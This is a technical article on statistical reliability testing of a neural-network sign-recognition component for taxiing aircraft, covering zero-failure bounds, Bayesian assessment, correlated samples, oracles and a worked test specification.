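For p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.05, n is 14,978. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, n is close to 3/p for any small p. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls the formula the success run theorem and gives the example that 59 samples without a failure show 95% reliability with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a component at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, not that a component that passed has a 95% probability of being good.

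The rule also rejects many good components. If a component misses only 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit, it has a 47% chance of getting through 14,978 encounters without a miss. The tester can improve its chances by allowing k misses in a longer test, where n must satisfy

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed from i = 0 to i = k.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a component at a quarter of the limit passes |
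|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,978 | 47% |
| 1 | about 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | about 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | about 38,800 | 87% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. If a tester plans for zero misses but extends the test to 23,700 encounters after seeing one, a component at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### How one failure changes an assessor's confidence

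The zero-failure rule does not use anything the assessor knew before the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes some of this knowledge into account. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the developers have met their own target. The method then calculates the confidence after the test for every probability distribution that fits these beliefs, and reports the lowest result.

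If a is the prior confidence, t the developers' target and b the required limit, the confidence after n encounters without a failure is

a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With a = 0.9, t = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and b = 2 × 10⁻⁴, the assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 5,000 encounters, a third of the number the zero-failure rule requires. The number is smaller in large part because the assessor's prior belief is already 90%.

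After one failure, the number of encounters required depends on the lowest failure probability the assessor had thought possible. If that limit is 10⁻⁶, the formula requires about 30,400 encounters in total. If it is 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 65,000, and if it is zero, no number is enough. An assessor who was 90% sure that the component practically never fails has to treat a failure as near-proof that this belief was wrong.

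Salako and Muhammad also show that missing detail in the records can make the assessor too confident. Their example is a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain 95% confidence, but one who knows that it was a false alarm may never regain it, because the prior beliefs allow for a good monitor whose few errors are all misses. Setting a minimum probability for each type of error, such as 10⁻¹⁵, makes the required number of runs finite again.

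A verdict after a failure shouldn't depend on a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, because nobody can measure one that small. A fixed number of allowed misses is easier to defend, and the Bayesian calculation is more useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on prior belief.

### Pai's bound of 26,393 images

Pai calculates a test size for the network's miss rate on single images. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε:

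P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). The measured miss rate may be at most 0.1 and the true one at most 0.124. Pai takes half the gap between them, 0.012, as the tolerance, and sets δ to 0.001:

ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393.

The inequality assumes that the images are independent and come from a representative distribution. It is pessimistic because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that varies as much as possible. A yes-or-no result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 but only 0.09 for a miss rate of 10%. Pai suggests using the normal approximation to the binomial instead, which needs only about 6,800 images for the same ε and δ.

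Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, its one-sided form requires 37 million encounters with no misses, while the zero-failure rule requires 14,978.

### Images of the same sign

Twelve images from one approach to a sign contain less information than 12 images of different signs. Let v be the variance of one image's result and r the correlation between any two results from the same approach. The variance of the number of misses among m images is

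m · v + m(m − 1) · r · v = m · v · [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size. For 12 images per approach and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Pai's 26,393 images, which would come from about 2,200 approaches, then have an effective sample size of only about 12,570. The tester would need about 4,620 approaches to raise it to 26,393. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect. The interval here is therefore 45% wider than it would be if the images were independent.

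The effective sample size has to be calculated from the correlation between misses. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that using the correlation between the underlying scores can give the wrong answer, and that a dataset's effective size depends on the quantity being estimated. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

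*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, because putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a first approximation. It also describes what happens when testers mix up their units. The model card for Claude 2, a language model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the model had answered each prompt five times. These figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response, just as a count of missed images is not enough to calculate the rate of missed signs.

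Counting whole encounters deals with dependence within an approach, but separate approaches can also be correlated. Suppose a tester records 15,000 approaches to 30 signs, 500 for each. If the correlation between approaches to the same sign is 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, and the 15,000 approaches provide about as much information as 295 independent ones. Repeated signs are a problem when 30 signs chosen for convenience have to represent thousands of others, but not when the tester draws the approaches at random from all those the aircraft will make.

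Failures can also cluster in time. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a model in which a failure on one run can make a failure on the next more likely. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, failures come in bursts of ten on average. Bursts are then a tenth as common as single failures would be at the same overall rate, so the zero-failure test needs about 150,000 encounters instead of 15,000. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao also warn that in the worst case even the slightest correlation can make a claim dangerously optimistic.

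Salako and Zhao modeled clustered failures and found that a test with no failures can sometimes give less confidence than one with a few. A system that fails rarely but in long bursts would also produce a long run of successes, whereas a few scattered failures are evidence against bursts.

### More inputs or more runs

When a predictor involves chance, the tester can spend a fixed budget on new inputs or on repeated runs of old ones. Let w(x) again be the probability of a failure on input x. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance of a result into the variance of w(x) between inputs, here V_input, and the average variance between runs on the same input, here V_run. With N inputs and R runs on each, the variance of the measured failure rate is

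(V_input + V_run / R) / N.

More runs per input reduce only the second term, while more inputs reduce both. For a fixed total of T = N × R runs, the variance is (R · V_input + V_run) / T, which is smallest at R = 1. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents that write code. Repeats do not reduce the variance for the model that always fails on the same 1% of inputs, because its V_run is zero. If the model instead fails at random on 1% of runs, V_input is zero and a repeat reduces the variance as much as a new input does.

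*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even with unlimited runs per problem, the confidence interval would have narrowed by only 14% for the median model and by no more than 23% for any model. Treating all the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

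New inputs usually cost more than repeats, since somebody has to record and label them. If a new input costs c_in and a run costs c_run, the best number of runs is

R = √[(V_run / V_input) · (c_in / c_run)].

Zhou and colleagues found a ratio of V_run to V_input of about 0.28. For a predictor with the same ratio, about five runs per approach would be best if recording a new approach cost 100 times as much as replaying an old one. The ratio depends on the model and its settings, so testers should measure it by running some of their inputs two or three times each.

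Repeated runs help more when testers compare two predictors on the same inputs, because differences in difficulty between inputs largely cancel out. Wang found that the variance between runs then usually exceeds the variance between inputs. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 percentage points with separate samples. Using the same problems for both models and averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. Testers can use this paired comparison to check whether a retrained predictor is worse than the old one.

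### Testing without labels

Labelling 15,000 approaches is expensive, but testers can sometimes get the expected output another way. They can use a surveyed airport map and the aircraft's position to work out when a sign is ahead. They can also use later events. For example, if a safety monitor allows a manoeuvre, testers can check the recording to see whether the manoeuvre led to danger. Salako and Muhammad point out that when the monitor intervenes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that the intervention was necessary. Testers then have to simulate what would have happened without it.

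Where no such source exists, testers can use a surrogate oracle, which judges outputs without knowing the correct answer. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), Guerriero built one from rules that people wrote, rules that a program extracted from the training data, and rules based on patterns in the network's output probabilities that had accompanied errors. He compared it with a majority vote of three networks, including the one under test. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, with 20,000 tests in each of five repetitions.

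| Oracle | Average error rate it reported | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with three kinds of rules | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Majority vote of three networks | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Guerriero prefers the surrogate because it overestimated the number of errors, which is the safer mistake. But it did so only because its false alarms outnumbered the errors it missed, which may not be true elsewhere. It also benefited from written rules that used whether a digit was below 5, information that an ordinary test wouldn't provide.

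The vote among the three networks must have missed at least 64% of the errors. The wrong answer wins whenever two of them make the same mistake. Marijan and Gotlieb cite classic research on ordinary software which found that separately written programs can contain the same errors. Networks trained on the same images are likely to have even more in common, and if none of those images shows a faded sign, all three may miss it. Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check, so *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated judgments by the same language model.

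Neither oracle could verify a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, because the surrogate's average error of 3.8 percentage points is almost 200 times as large. Disagreement between models is still a good way to find images that people should label. But images found this way aren't a random sample, so the tester can't use them to calculate a failure rate.

### Checking why a test passed

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed adding a requirement to ISO 26262 that testers analyse the results to confirm why each test passed or failed. They regard a pass for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality. For example, a network might report a No Entry sign because it recognises the junction where the sign stands. It would pass every test at that junction but miss the same sign elsewhere.

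The proposal relies on methods that explain a network's output, such as LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. An expert then judges whether those features are relevant. These explanations are estimates and may be wrong, so a direct experiment is often better. The tester can paint the sign out of the images and run the network again. If the network still detects a sign, something else caused the detection.

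Nobody can examine 15,000 passes by hand, but a sample is enough to detect a common problem. If 59 randomly chosen passes all depend on the sign, the tester has 95% confidence that at least 95% of all passes do. This makes the measured failure rate more likely to hold at airports that were not in the test, although it doesn't lower the rate itself.

### How a verdict can mislead

A larger sample doesn't help if the test data are unlike operation. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, explains that any inference from failure-free driving relies on the system and the way people use it staying the same. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. Counting alone gives this result an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the method adds further uncertainty to allow for doubts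 about the dataset. This is sensible, but the counts don't determine how much to add.

An average can hide a failing subgroup. If 300 of 15,000 encounters take place in fog and the component misses none of them, the test shows only that its miss rate in fog is below about 1%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) calculates a separate confidence interval for each group of similar states. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups so that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence. With 20 groups and a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in each, the zero-failure rule would then require about 600,000 encounters in total.

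A pass/fail verdict doesn't need this correction if the component must pass in every group. A component with one bad group passes only if that group passes, and the probability of that is already at most 5%. Dropping the correction halves the total to about 300,000. Engineers can reduce it much further by setting a looser limit for rare conditions, provided the overall limit still holds.

Choosing which results count after seeing them makes a test easier to pass. Suppose developers test ten versions of a component, all exactly at the limit, and release whichever passes. If each version has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testers also make the test easier to pass if they decide after a miss that the sign was too dirty to count. Salay and Czarnecki's check on the reasons for failures must not be used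 to remove failures from the count.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence is worth after the environment changes. In their example, a car has driven without failure in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off as the winter evidence grows.

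The method assumes that the system has not changed, so it doesn't cover retraining. With recorded data, testers can run the new model on the old encounters. But if the developers have used those encounters to improve the model, such as by training on the misses, the test needs new ones.

### A worked test specification

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) specifies a test by its data and their source, the measurement and the condition for passing, and the context. In one example, a model that identifies flowers must recognise blurred photographs as often as sharp ones, according to a statistical test at the 5% level. If "no significant difference" counts as a pass, a small test is easier to pass than a large one. With 20 photographs of each kind, even a drop from 90% to 70% would not be significant. The zero-failure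 rule avoids this problem, because a shorter test can't support the same claim.

The specification below covers one requirement on the aircraft component, that it miss (fail to confirm) fewer than 2 in 10,000 No Entry signs. It allows two misses, so that a component whose miss rate is a quarter of the limit has a good chance of passing. False alarms need a separate specification.

| Element | Specification |
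|---|---|
| Item under test | The complete component: preprocessing, network and confirmation code. The tester records the version of the trained parameters and switches learning off. |
| Test environment | The aircraft's own chip and number format, one image at a time |
| Precondition | A No Entry sign is ahead and unobstructed, the aircraft is taxiing at 30 knots or less within the operational design domain, and the camera works and is calibrated |
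| Input | The first 12 successive images after the aircraft comes within 85 metres of the sign |
| Expected output | "Sign confirmed" |
| Test oracle | A surveyed airport map and the aircraft's recorded position. Two people check separately that the sign is unobstructed, before anyone runs the component. |
| Main sample | 31,500 encounters, drawn at random from recordings of the whole fleet at all airports in the domain. None come from approaches used in development. |
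| Samples by condition | At least 3,150 encounters each at night, in rain, in fog, in low sun and with worn signs. The tester draws extra encounters at random where the main sample has too few, and does not add them to the main sample. |
| Runs | One per encounter. The tester replays each miss ten times to see if it recurs, but the first run counts. |
| Check of reasons | The tester paints the sign out of 59 randomly chosen encounters that passed and runs the component again |
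| Rule for passing | At most two misses in the main sample, at most two in each condition, and no confirmation in any of the 59 altered encounters |
| Changes to the test | No extra encounters after a miss and no exclusions after the first run |
| Validity | This version, this hardware and these airports. A retrained network needs a new test, with new encounters if developers have used any of the old ones. |

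The main sample bounds the overall miss probability at 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. At two signs per flight, it corresponds to 15,750 flights. The sample for each condition is a tenth of that size and bounds the miss probability in that condition at 2 × 10⁻³. The safety team has to decide whether a bound ten times the overall one is acceptable in fog.

With three misses in the main sample, the component fails even though its measured miss rate, about 1 in 10,500, is less than half the limit. A fail in this case means the test has not shown that the component meets the requirement, which is different from showing that it doesn't.
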